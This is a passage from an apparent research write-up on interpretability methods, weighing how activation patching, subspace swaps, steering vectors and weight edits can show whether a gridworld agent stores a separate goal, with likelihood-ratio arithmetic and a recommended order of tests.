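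The failed patch matters more if the tester made it at the same layer and token as the swap. A full patch also replaces the subspace that the swap edited, so if that subspace really held the target, the patch should have worked. Say the chance of failure after a successful swap is only 0.1 if the target is separate. If there are only habits, the swap probably worked through a dormant pathway, and the full patch might fail 60% of the time. The patch's ratio is then 0.1 / 0.6, and the total is

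10 × 1 × 0.167 ≈ 1.7

The probability drops from 89% to about 63%, even though the three results are the same. A failed patch at a distant layer would have lowered it much less, so a report needs to include the location of each edit.

The figure of 0.05 for how often agents made of habits pass the downstream-use test may also be too low, because an agent with a selector between two sets of habits would pass easily. If such agents are common enough to raise the figure to 0.2, the swap's ratio falls from 10 to 2.5, and even the calculation that assumes independence gives only 2.1. Writing in a colour that no lamp has ever shown would help to identify these agents, since a selector with two settings should fail that test, whereas it would pass a repeat of the swap at the next layer.

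### A recommended order of tests

The best order puts each test after the ones needed to interpret it:

1. Change the lamp and measure how well the unedited agent responds, then try the planned methods on networks with a known structure.
2. Patch whole activations across all layers and groups of positions, using donors from different layouts.
3. Where a patch works, swap only the target, then move the ball, close a door and try a new colour.
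4. At the same place, add a vector at natural size and then at larger sizes.
5. Make a rank-one weight edit, and after that fine-tune under tight limits.

The first step sets the ceiling for every later score and shows whether the methods can detect a goal slot. It also needs a positive control for the edit. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of how a language model gambles, steered along a direction meant to represent whether a gain or loss had been cashed in. This had little effect on the bets, so the researchers also tested whether steering could change the model's answer when they asked it directly whether the gain or loss had been cashed in. In the grid, reading the target with a probe at later layers serves as the positive control.

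Activation patching comes before steering, even though an added vector is easier to try, because a vector's failure is hard to interpret until a full patch has shown whether that part of the network affects the behavior. Patching in activations from runs with different layouts also helps distinguish a goal from a location before the tester spends time tuning a vector.

In the worked example, the swap is decisive mainly if it succeeds. A failure would only halve the odds, because its likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. Running the swap where a full patch already works makes a failure more informative and avoids searching for subspaces in places that don't affect the target. The tester should also remove the target's value by setting it to its average over all lamps. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses this type of edit alongside steering. If swapping the value redirects the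 agent but removing it changes nothing, the agent may not normally rely on that subspace.

By the fourth step, adding a vector reveals little more about whether the goal is stored separately, but it can still show how behaviour changes with the vector's strength. Testers should report that strength relative to the length of the activations. In the Qwen3 family, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found that the same raw strength shifted activations by 12 to 27% of their length, depending on the model.

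Weight edits come last because they take more work and because optimisation gives them more freedom to create a mechanism that wasn't there. Unlike the earlier tests, they examine whether training could reach the new goal through a small change. If a swap has already found a subspace that controls the target, we can predict that a successful weight edit should change the activations mainly within that subspace. If an edit redirects the agent while the subspace still encodes "red", it has worked through some other mechanism.
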